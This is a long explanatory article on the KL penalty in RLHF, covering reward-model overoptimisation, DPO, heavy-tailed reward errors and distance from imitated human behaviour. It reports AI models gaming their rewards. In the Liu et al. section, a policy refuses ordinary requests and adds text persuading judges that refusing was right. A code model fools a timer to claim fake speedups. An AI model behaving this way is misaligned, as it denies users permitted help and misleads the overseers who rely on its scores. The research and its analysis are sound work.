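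Supervised fine-tuning is an easier place to start. It usually produces the reference model, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the choice of dataset had a large effect on the positions expressed in a model's answers. Training on WildChat made answers more neutral, while training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made them more supportive of whatever the question was about. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and about 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, so developers could have predicted much of this by checking the data. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues that describes a similar role for supervised fine-tuning in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

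Before freezing a model as the reference, developers could apply the same check to sycophancy by measuring how often the model follows misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues instead tried to repair the finished models. As a model chose its answer, they subtracted the internal pattern linked to flipping. At a strength that left at least 90% of the already correct answers intact, this corrected only 7% to 20% of the flipped ones. Changing the fine-tuning data to prevent the habit may work better, but they did not test that.

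Even a much better reference model gives little protection against a reward that strongly favours a flaw. If the flawed response's reward is 1 higher than the good one's and β is 0.1, a flaw found in 1% of the reference model's responses still ends up in 99.5% of the fine-tuned model's.

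## Does the penalty prevent reward exploitation or only delay it?

When β and the reference model stay fixed, the policy stops moving away from the reference model once a little more distance would add as much to the penalty as to the proxy reward. The critics' third objection, that the penalty only slows down exploitation of the reward, is therefore false in this case if taken literally. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the policy stops 1/(2β²) nats from the reference model, however long training lasts. That distance is 12.5 nats at β = 0.2, 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.05.

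If the developer keeps resetting the reference model, as NVIDIA did in ProRL, the penalty only slows the model's drift from the base model without limiting how far it can eventually go.

With a fixed reference model, the complaint that the penalty "only slows" exploitation could still be fair in three senses. First, the penalty may not improve true reward at a given distance, so that a penalised policy 20 nats from its reference is no better than an unpenalised one at 20 nats. A developer could then drop the penalty and stop training early. Second, the policy may stop beyond the distance at which true reward starts to fall, in which case a larger β would help. Third, the policy may exploit the reward from the start, while true reward is still rising. This needs a better reward, because no choice of β removes the exploitation without also removing the improvement.

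### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes with a policy's distance from its starting model. Asking people to judge every policy would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, with PPO and separately with best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

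One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado. Between the two, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts don't follow a clean trend, though. Out of 30,000 responses, the top one was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is a stand-in for true reward and also makes mistakes.

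Averaged over many prompts, the results of reinforcement learning followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The same α worked for every size of proxy, while β was smaller for larger proxies, so their gold reward peaks higher and at a larger d. Best-of-n followed a slightly different curve, d(α − βd). The researchers chose that form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

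The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). For every proxy, the gain at x times this d is x(1 − ln x) times the peak gain, so the curves differ only in the position and height of their peaks.

| KL divergence as a multiple of the best | Gain in true reward as a share of the best |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 60% |
| 1/4 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |
| 16 | −155% |

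Stopping too soon therefore loses much less of the gain than stopping too late. If the distance also varies as 1/β², as it does for normally distributed rewards, a penalty coefficient twice the ideal still keeps 85% of the gain. Half the ideal keeps 61%, and a coefficient 2.7 times too small loses all of it. A developer who is unsure about the coefficient has good reason to err on the high side. These figures are only a rule of thumb, and the fitted curve is unreliable very close to the reference model, where its slope becomes infinite.

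Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to the policy leaving the range of text the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer in its training data. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high score always raises the true reward on average, though by less than the score suggests. The penalty is meant to address the problem of the policy leaving the proxy's training range, so the idea behind it is sound.

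### The penalty did not move the peak

The researchers had trained all of those policies without a KL penalty. They then kept a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy fixed and varied the penalty coefficient. With a large coefficient, both the distance and the gold score levelled off during training. But at any given distance, the penalised policies had the same gold score as the unpenalised one. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, since a developer could have reached the same gold score by stopping the unpenalised run at that distance.

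Theory predicts something close to this, because idealised training without a penalty, if stopped early, gives the same policy as training with one. The proxy scores should then match too, but the penalised policies had higher proxy scores at the same distance. The two kinds of training therefore produced different policies that happened to get equal scores from the gold model.

One possible reason is that the penalty discourages changes that earn no reward, so a penalised policy gets more proxy reward for each nat. With a nearly perfect proxy, this extra reward would have raised the true reward too. Here it did not, which suggests that it came from exploiting the proxy's errors. Penalised runs also need more training steps to cover the same distance, which may let them find more exploits. Either way, the discrepancy should shrink as the proxy improves, but the experiment can't confirm this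 because it used only one size of proxy.

The discrepancy matters to anyone who judges a run by its proxy reward, because at the same distance from the base model, the penalised policy has a higher proxy score than the unpenalised one but no higher gold score. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments because of this larger gap between proxy and gold scores. They also observe that PPO's limit on the size of each update, which indirectly slows the drift, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and say they don't know why.

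They warn that the finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. The finding is good evidence that the penalty doesn't always improve true reward at a given distance from the base model, but one set of runs can't show that it never does.

### Does the policy stop in time?

A penalty that works like early stopping would still be useful if it stopped the policy near the peak. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used the Qwen3 models as judges in GRPO training.

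When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum of 9 from them, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The researchers then used their largest judge of this kind, with 14 billion parameters, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All four runs showed much the same exploitation as the run without a penalty.

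These coefficients were probably weaker than they look. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so the penalty's effective strength depends on that spread. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 2 points, a coefficient of 0.1 acts like 0.2 on the original reward scale. If the policy has settled into one high-scoring style and the standard deviation is 0.1, the same coefficient acts like 0.01. The penalty therefore weakens as the responses become more alike, which may be when the policy has found an exploit. The experiment shows that common coefficients can fail to stop a policy in time, but a larger one might have succeeded.

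Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tried a much larger coefficient on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) began to fall, while its accuracy on the training problems was still rising. They then went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model, and resumed training with a penalty. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall. With β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but didn't improve.

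This failure differed from the ones with learned judges. The reward was correct on the training problems, but the policy had learned habits that didn't carry over to new ones, which is closer to overfitting than to exploiting a judge's errors. The reference was also an already trained model. When Huang and colleagues used the base model instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

They blame the failure partly on the direction in which the penalty measures distance. Because the penalty averages over the policy's own responses, it is large when the policy writes text that the reference model rarely writes, but small when the policy abandons text that the reference model often writes. If the reference model has ten equally likely ways of solving a problem, a policy that keeps only one of them is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, away, which gives a penalty of 0.23 at β = 0.1. Averaging over the reference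 model's responses instead would make the distance infinite. In the experiment, raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the divergence in the other direction fell much more slowly.

To fix this, they added one correct response from the reference model to every group of samples, which kept training stable without a penalty. This and a change to the training objective together raised AIME accuracy from 37% to 43% over 200 more steps. They tested no penalty coefficients between 0.1 and 1, so an intermediate one might have worked better. If a curve like the one from Gao and colleagues applies here, a tenfold step could easily skip the best coefficient.

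A larger β did prevent one common exploit, padded responses. People often prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to give them higher scores, and policies then pad their responses. In *ODIN* (2024), researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland trained the chat model Vicuna-7B with PPO and values of β from 0.0025 to 0.02. Larger values prevented excessive growth in length, but they also kept the policy closer to the original model, and its results in comparisons judged by GPT-4 got worse. When the researchers capped the reward, changing β made little difference.

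Changing the reward model worked better. The ordinary reward model identified the preferred response in 87% of test pairs where that response was longer, but in only 39% where it was shorter, which is worse than guessing. The researchers gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and used only the second in reinforcement learning. Overall accuracy on the test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The resulting policies scored better than ordinary ones of the same response length, and eight student raters preferred them too. The new reward model was still right only 45% of the time when the preferred response was shorter, so it reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

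### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet policies trained with it also get better and then worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which learn from the same comparisons with different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

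In most cases, quality rose with distance from the reference model and then fell. Models with a small β were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the results support the rise and fall in quality more than the exact formula.

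The decline has a different cause here. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each pair have changed relative to one another, so it doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose that two labellers disagree about responses A and B, which the reference model gives equal probability. DPO's loss is at its minimum if the policy gives each of them 50%, but also if it gives each of them 1% and puts the other 98% on a response C that nobody has compared with anything. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

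An explicit KL penalty would discourage this. If the reference model gives C only 1%, raising it to 98% adds 4.4 nats of divergence, and the policy would need enough additional reward to offset the penalty. The β in DPO does not penalise drift outside the compared pairs in this way. Overoptimisation in DPO is therefore only weak evidence against the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, even though both methods come from the same objective.

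One exception favours the anchor. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO controlled the distance from the base model much better, and there was little or no overoptimisation. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, whereas DPO always gains a little from widening it. This fits the idea that a limit on distance prevents overoptimisation when the method actually enforces it.

### Exploitation on the way up

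True reward can rise while the policy is already exploiting the proxy. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have the same variance, only half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, even when the policy is just one nat from the reference model. A larger β reduces the total gain but doesn't change that proportion.

The tilted distribution leads to the same conclusion for individual responses. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy alone determines which one the optimal policy prefers. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the policy prefers the worse one at every β. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the more general point that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, because it depends only on the two models' probabilities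 and not on which answers are correct.

Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone explained more of a trained model's departure from its reference model when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features. A tight constraint may therefore keep the model near its reference while making its changes more superficial.

A strong penalty can restore exploitation that training would have reduced. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies automatic checks that accept some wrong answers. In one experiment, training lowered the share of exploiting answers among the accepted ones by about 10 percentage points compared with the base model. Raising β to 0.3 brought that share back to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The tilted distribution predicts this for answers with equal rewards. In other versions of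 the experiment, training raised the exploiting share by as much as 66 points, so a pull towards the base model's proportions would have helped.

### Changing the curve

Moving the peak itself requires a better proxy or a different way of using it. One method is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the fitted constants stay the same after each retraining and that the square-root distances from successive rounds add up. With k rounds in place of one, the gain at distance d becomes

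R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

By this formula, the best gain is k times as large and occurs at k times the original d. The formula must break down when the rounds become very short, so ten rounds are unlikely to multiply the gain by ten. But it shows how retraining differs from a penalty, which didn't move the peak. Retraining doesn't help with the part of the proxy's gain that was illusory from the start, because that part affects α, which stays the same in this formula.

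Another approach is to steer the policy towards responses for which the proxy reward is accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues, under certain assumptions, that a very sharp peak in the proxy reward is a sign of error in the reward model. Its method therefore favours flatter optima, where small changes to the policy make little difference to the reward. The policy can then move far from its reference, provided that its reward doesn't disappear when the wording changes slightly.

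### Cases where the anchor clearly helped

These results don't contradict early experiments such as Ziegler and colleagues' work on positive continuations, in which the model wrote readable text with the penalty and gibberish without it. Those experiments showed that some limit on distance was necessary, but not that a penalty was better than stopping the unpenalised run early. Showing that would require comparing policies at equal distances, as Gao and colleagues did.

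A penalty might well have won that comparison. The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward did not account for grammar, but the penalty favours text that is probable under the reference model, which tends to be grammatical. A penalty can also limit some of the drift in length, phrasing and layout that the reward neither encourages nor discourages. In the experiments with a gold model, the proxies had been trained on comparisons of overall quality and could presumably detect gibberish without a penalty, so the penalty had less to add.

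The penalty also makes it less important to stop training at the right time. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grows in proportion to the steps. By their curve, a run that peaks at step 1,000 will have lost its whole gain by about step 2,700. A penalised run that has settled at a good distance from the base model can continue for thousands of steps without much harm. A developer could get the same protection by stopping the run at a fixed KL divergence, but would need to know what value to choose.

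### What early stopping needs

To stop at the peak, a developer needs a measure of true reward that stays reliable throughout training. The proxy doesn't work because it keeps rising after true reward has begun to fall. Human judgement is better but expensive. A developer needs about 2,000 comparisons for each checkpoint to reliably distinguish one whose responses people prefer 61% of the time from one whose responses they prefer 58% of the time. For mathematics, a set of unseen problems works well, and Huang and colleagues used one to choose their checkpoints. No such test exists for most of the open-ended requests people make of a chatbot.

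Liu and colleagues found that a policy could learn to fool a stronger model used as an affordable substitute. They repeated their training with small judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning to reason before giving a score. This time, instead of falling, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for most of the run, then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the responses of the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text to persuade the judge that refusing was right.

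The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time on a well-known creative writing benchmark. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn about this behaviour, but the judge still gave high scores. A developer who planned to stop training when the gold judge's scores fell would have let this run continue and kept the worst checkpoint.

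These runs had no KL penalty, and the researchers tested the penalty only with the judges that didn't reason, so it is unclear whether it would have blocked the strategy here. It could have, because an ordinary chat model very rarely writes such responses, and a model would have to move far from it to write them routinely. Limiting distance has an advantage over early stopping here because it doesn't rely on any judge during the run.

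Choosing the limit still requires a trustworthy measure of true reward beforehand, and a limit that suits one run may not suit the next. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so a developer might be able to use a small policy to find the right limit with less compute. But the peak moved when they changed the size of the proxy, and Aouad and colleagues' work suggests that it also depends on the amount of preference data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it. The developers who most need that hedge have no reliable measure of true reward, so they are also the least able to tell whether β is large enough.

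## Can a model exploit the reward without moving far?

A policy can exploit its reward while staying close to the reference model, so a large β does not always keep exploitation small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when a proxy reward occasionally makes enormous errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no movement from the reference model and no gain in true reward. In the experiments with gold reward models, by contrast, exploitation grew as the policy moved away from its reference model.

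### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward of a response into its true reward and an error, which is positive when the proxy overrates the response. Their result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

An error has a light tail if the chance of a value above t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e⁻ᵗ. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks even faster, and the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is less than one in 10²³. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for example, one error in a million exceeds 1,000, and one in a trillion exceeds a million.

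### A large gain at almost no distance

Take errors with that 1/t² tail, and change the policy so that errors above a million occur once in 100,000 responses instead of once in a trillion. All other responses keep their proportions. Errors above a million average two million under this distribution, so the average proxy reward rises by 2,000,000/100,000, or 20. The distance from the reference model is

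0.00001 × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + 0.99999 × ln(0.99999) ≈ 0.00015 nats

If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the σ√(2K) ceiling means a gain of 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200 nats. Here the overrated responses have become ten million times as common, a log-ratio of 16 nats each, but the KL divergence stays small because it averages over all responses and only one in 100,000 is affected. Aiming at rarer and larger errors yields even more gain per nat.

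| Size of error | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | Distance in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.0059 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Above 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 million | 200 | 0.0000024 |

The general proof follows the same steps. Choose any gain c, and give errors above t a total probability of c/t. The average then rises by roughly c or more, and for large t the distance is at most about

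(c/t) × ln(1/P(t))

where P(t) is the chance of such an error under the reference model. For an exponential tail, ln(1/P(t)) equals t, so the distance stays near c however large t becomes. For a normal tail it grows like t²/2, and the distance increases with t. For a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

This argument about reward distributions also applies to language models. The policy can multiply the probability of every response whose reward is above the threshold by the same factor, which makes the distance between the two models equal to the distance between their reward distributions. Every distribution over whole responses corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities.

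If the reward is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, because Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite. A real model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues still count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

### Wasted optimisation or harm?

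In the worked example, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses come from practically the same distribution as before. If the true reward is normally distributed, a policy 0.00015 nats away from the base model can change the average true reward by at most 0.017 standard deviations. The proxy reward rises by 20, but the developer gets back roughly the model that training started from.

"Catastrophic" therefore means that the optimisation was wasted. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, as opposed to the strong form, in which it does harm.

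Even rare responses can matter on average if a single one does enough damage. Nonsense that the reward overrates wastes one user's time, but an agent that deletes a company's records once in 100,000 tasks could do more damage than all its other work is worth. At that rate, a model answering a billion prompts a day would produce 10,000 such failures daily. When rare failures are this damaging, the true reward has a heavy lower tail, and a small KL divergence no longer limits how far its average can fall.

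This kind of policy is also hard to spot by reading samples. Someone who read 10,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one of the rare ones. Kwa and colleagues' blog post on the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, distinguishes such a policy from a model that behaves well while it waits for a chance to seize power. The rare responses require no plan or awareness, and their frequency doesn't depend on when a takeover would succeed.

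### When the error is harmless

The same paper has a more encouraging theorem. If the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit.

This follows from the tilted distribution, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp((true reward + error)/β), or exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). If the true reward and the error are independent under the reference model, they stay independent after the tilt. The true reward then has the same distribution as it would under a perfect proxy, and the error only increases the distance from the reference model. This result requires the tails to shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do, because otherwise there is no optimum at small β.

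Independence means that knowing how good a response is doesn't help you predict how much the proxy overrates it. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, and the blog post calls the assumption "pretty unrealistic". The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true reward. They say OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

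### Light tails are not enough

Dependence can do a lot of damage without any heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where true reward and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Under strong selection for the proxy, each unit of proxy reward brings

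(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

units of true reward. The tilted distribution has the same ratio at every β. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, so the true reward falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the proxy gains. This proxy tends to overrate bad responses and underrate good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for true rewards that vary more than the error, which rules out a negative ratio.

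They also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors go to the worst responses. Selecting for the proxy in this example drives the true reward to its lowest possible value, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

The dependence can be much subtler. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average, and has a normal error with variance 4 for the rest. At every level of true reward, the errors average zero. Yet nearly all the top scores go to middling responses with lucky errors, so the true reward levels off however strong the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, the upper edge of the noisy range.)

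Real reward models show a similar pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n therefore favours correct answers at first, but with enough draws the top score can come from a wrong answer. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of draws increased.

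The same thing can happen under a KL penalty. If both sets of scores are normal, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp[gap/β − (difference in variances)/(2β²)]

where the gap is between the two averages. Suppose the gap is 1, the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, and half of the reference model's answers are correct. The optimal policy is right 67% of the time at β = 0.69, about 51% at β = 0.35 and under 3% at β = 0.2. So an ordinary bell-shaped reward can produce the familiar rise and fall.

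*Whether or Where?* (2026), which covers 13 learned reward models, reports that the top-scoring wrong answers on one programming benchmark were polished rather than malformed. A penalty that favours text typical of the reference model probably does little to prevent such errors.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because a heavy tail in the error would usually show up in the scores.

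Sampling reveals little about very rare responses, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm designed to find text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The best input scored 2.24 on Starling, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy at that distance could gain up to just over five standard deviations, so this would be a very poor way to exploit Starling.

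Later work mostly supports this for ordinary text. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 samples from each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem and scored them with a newer reward model. The upper tail of the scores was close to that of a normal distribution.

None of these samples can rule out the kind of error in the worked example, which occurs once in a trillion responses. Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports an apparent difference in tail shape of 0.28 in toxicity scores from 2,000 prompts, which shrank to 0.009 with 30,000. Scores confined between 0 and 1 also looked heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to log-odds. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not test whether their estimates were stable.

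Training can lead a policy to outputs whose rewards are distributed quite differently. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find token sequences that a Skywork reward model overrates, under a KL penalty with β = 1. The policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. This shows that a reward model can give extreme scores under attack even if its scores on ordinary text are well behaved. But the theorem concerns the tail under the reference model, and the experiment passed token sequences to the reward model without the prompt, which made the attack easier than in normal training.

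Zhang and colleagues also made a proxy reward heavy-tailed on purpose, by raising its absolute value to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising with distance from the base model, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The theorem describes policies that barely move from the base model, so this result is instead ordinary overoptimisation made worse by outliers. The stronger model's scores held up better under a penalty that penalises large probability ratios more heavily.

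### Rewards for agents

Kwa and colleagues expect heavier tails when the reward comes from events in the world. In their blog post, they mention wealth and financial returns, which are heavy-tailed, and simulated robots that exploit faulty physics to reach values thousands of times higher than normal. An agent rewarded for its expected wealth might do best with a tiny chance of hacking its bank account.

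When a model is trained to write fast code for graphics chips, the natural reward is how many times faster the new program runs. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way and tested it on 250 programs. The median speedup was 1.42 times, the mean 3.12 and the maximum 120. During training, the model also learned to start extra streams of work that the timer did not measure properly, and got credit for an 18-fold speedup that was entirely artificial.

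These figures come from different programs, whereas the theorem concerns many responses to the same prompt, and 250 values cannot establish a heavy tail. But they show how much a few extreme results can dominate an average. They also show that extreme rewards can be deserved, since one 64-fold speedup was real. The model had replaced a full matrix multiplication with a calculation that needed much less computation.

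### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward of each response, which removes the theorem's premise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from its reference can raise its average reward by at most √(K/2). At 0.00015 nats, that is less than 0.01.

Developers of code-writing agents already do this for practical reasons. Dai, Wu and colleagues found in *CUDA Agent* (2026) that using raw speedup as the reward was sensitive to outliers and favoured easy problems. They instead gave −1 for incorrect code, 1 for correct code, 2 if it also ran more than 5% faster than the standard version, and 3 if it beat an automatically optimised version by that margin too. This worked significantly better than rewarding the speedup itself. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a reward based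 on the logarithm of the speedup, with no extra credit for speedups beyond 16 times.

GRPO limits how large a score one response can get, because it scales rewards by their spread within each group. In a group of 16, a response with a reward of a million among 15 with rewards near zero gets a score of about 3.9, and a reward of a billion would get the same. The outlier still does damage, because it shrinks the differences among the other 15 scores to almost nothing.

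A cap on reward has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average reward makes things worse, because a policy can reach the cap through rare, extreme responses while staying close to the reference model.

Bounding the reward discards useful information when large gains or losses are real. A trading agent whose reward stops rising at a profit of $1,000 and stops falling at a loss of $1,000 has no reason to prefer losing $1,000 to losing $1 million. A bound also doesn't remove common exploits. A program that fooled the timer could still earn the full 3 points under Dai and colleagues' scheme, and a policy can go from using an exploit 1% of the time to using it most of the time while staying within 4 nats of the base model.

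### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training produces them. In the worked example, ten million responses sampled at the starting rate would have a one in 100,000 chance of including even one error above a million. Training might instead reach large errors through smaller ones, but it would then probably make the exploit common and move the policy far from the base model.

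The penalised objective also favours a policy that always gives a single response with a very high reward. If the base model gives that response with a probability of one in a trillion, the policy is only 27.6 nats away. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 2.8, while the reward is over a million. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the policies that stay close to the base model as one family of high-scoring policies, and think it more likely that the reward and the distance both grow without limit. In that case, the result depends on how good the most overrated responses really are.

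A KL budget might increase the incentive for rare exploitation. Ziegler and colleagues' method of adjusting β to hold a target distance works much like such a budget. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a policy under a KL budget can raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and reduce its distance from the reference model by giving up some quality in its other responses. They expect true reward to end up near the reference model's level, but they base this on a toy model and did not test it in training.

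A commenter on the blog post objected that a developer could easily catch such exploits, because the policy would have to produce some during training to learn them, and rewards large enough to matter at such low frequencies would stand out in the logs. The reply agreed that the criticism was fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the claim about telling such a policy from its base model. It still raised the worry that, under future training methods, a model might pursue high rewards in situations it had never encountered in training, or learn from internal simulations that people cannot inspect.

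## Does staying close keep behaviour trustworthy over long tasks?

The argument for the penalty as a safeguard is that if the reference model behaves acceptably, a policy close to it should too. This argument has two weaknesses, and both matter more as tasks get longer. First, the reference model only imitates people, and it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. Second, a policy can stay close to the reference model in every action while the actions together lead to an outcome that the reference model rarely reaches.

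### Close to the imitator, far from the people

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) treat the rule in the title as the purpose of the penalty. The penalty would enforce that rule if developers could measure distance from trusted people directly, because any action those people never take would make the penalty infinite. In practice, developers measure distance from a model trained to predict what those people do.

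Cohen and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a policy can be close to a model of people but far from the people themselves. Suppose that people never choose a certain action, like a coin that never lands heads, and that a model of them gives this action a probability of 1%. The people are only 0.01 nats from the model, so it is an excellent imitation by the usual measure. A policy that copies the model exactly is at zero distance from it, but the policy's distance from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

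The divergence is infinite only if people never choose heads, and a policy that errs 1% of the time may not be very dangerous. The larger worry is that training can amplify the error. Suppose people choose heads once in a billion times and the model chooses heads 1% of the time. A policy that chooses heads half the time would be 9.7 nats from people but only 1.6 nats from the model.

The two distances differ so much because they average over different things. Pretraining averages over text that people wrote, so it hardly penalises a model for spreading a little probability over things people never do. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, and reinforcement learning can push the policy towards responses whose probability the reference model overestimates. This fault can appear even if the people in the data behaved perfectly, unlike a bias the reference model learned from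 them.

### Why simple behaviour is hard to rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse in unfamiliar situations. An imitator there has little evidence about what people would do, so a careful one keeps some probability on many different actions. It should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, since simple explanations deserve more credence than complicated ones. "Do whatever maximises the reward" is a simple rule, even if following it has complicated consequences. Training a policy on the reward can therefore make this behaviour common, because the imitator has not ruled it out.

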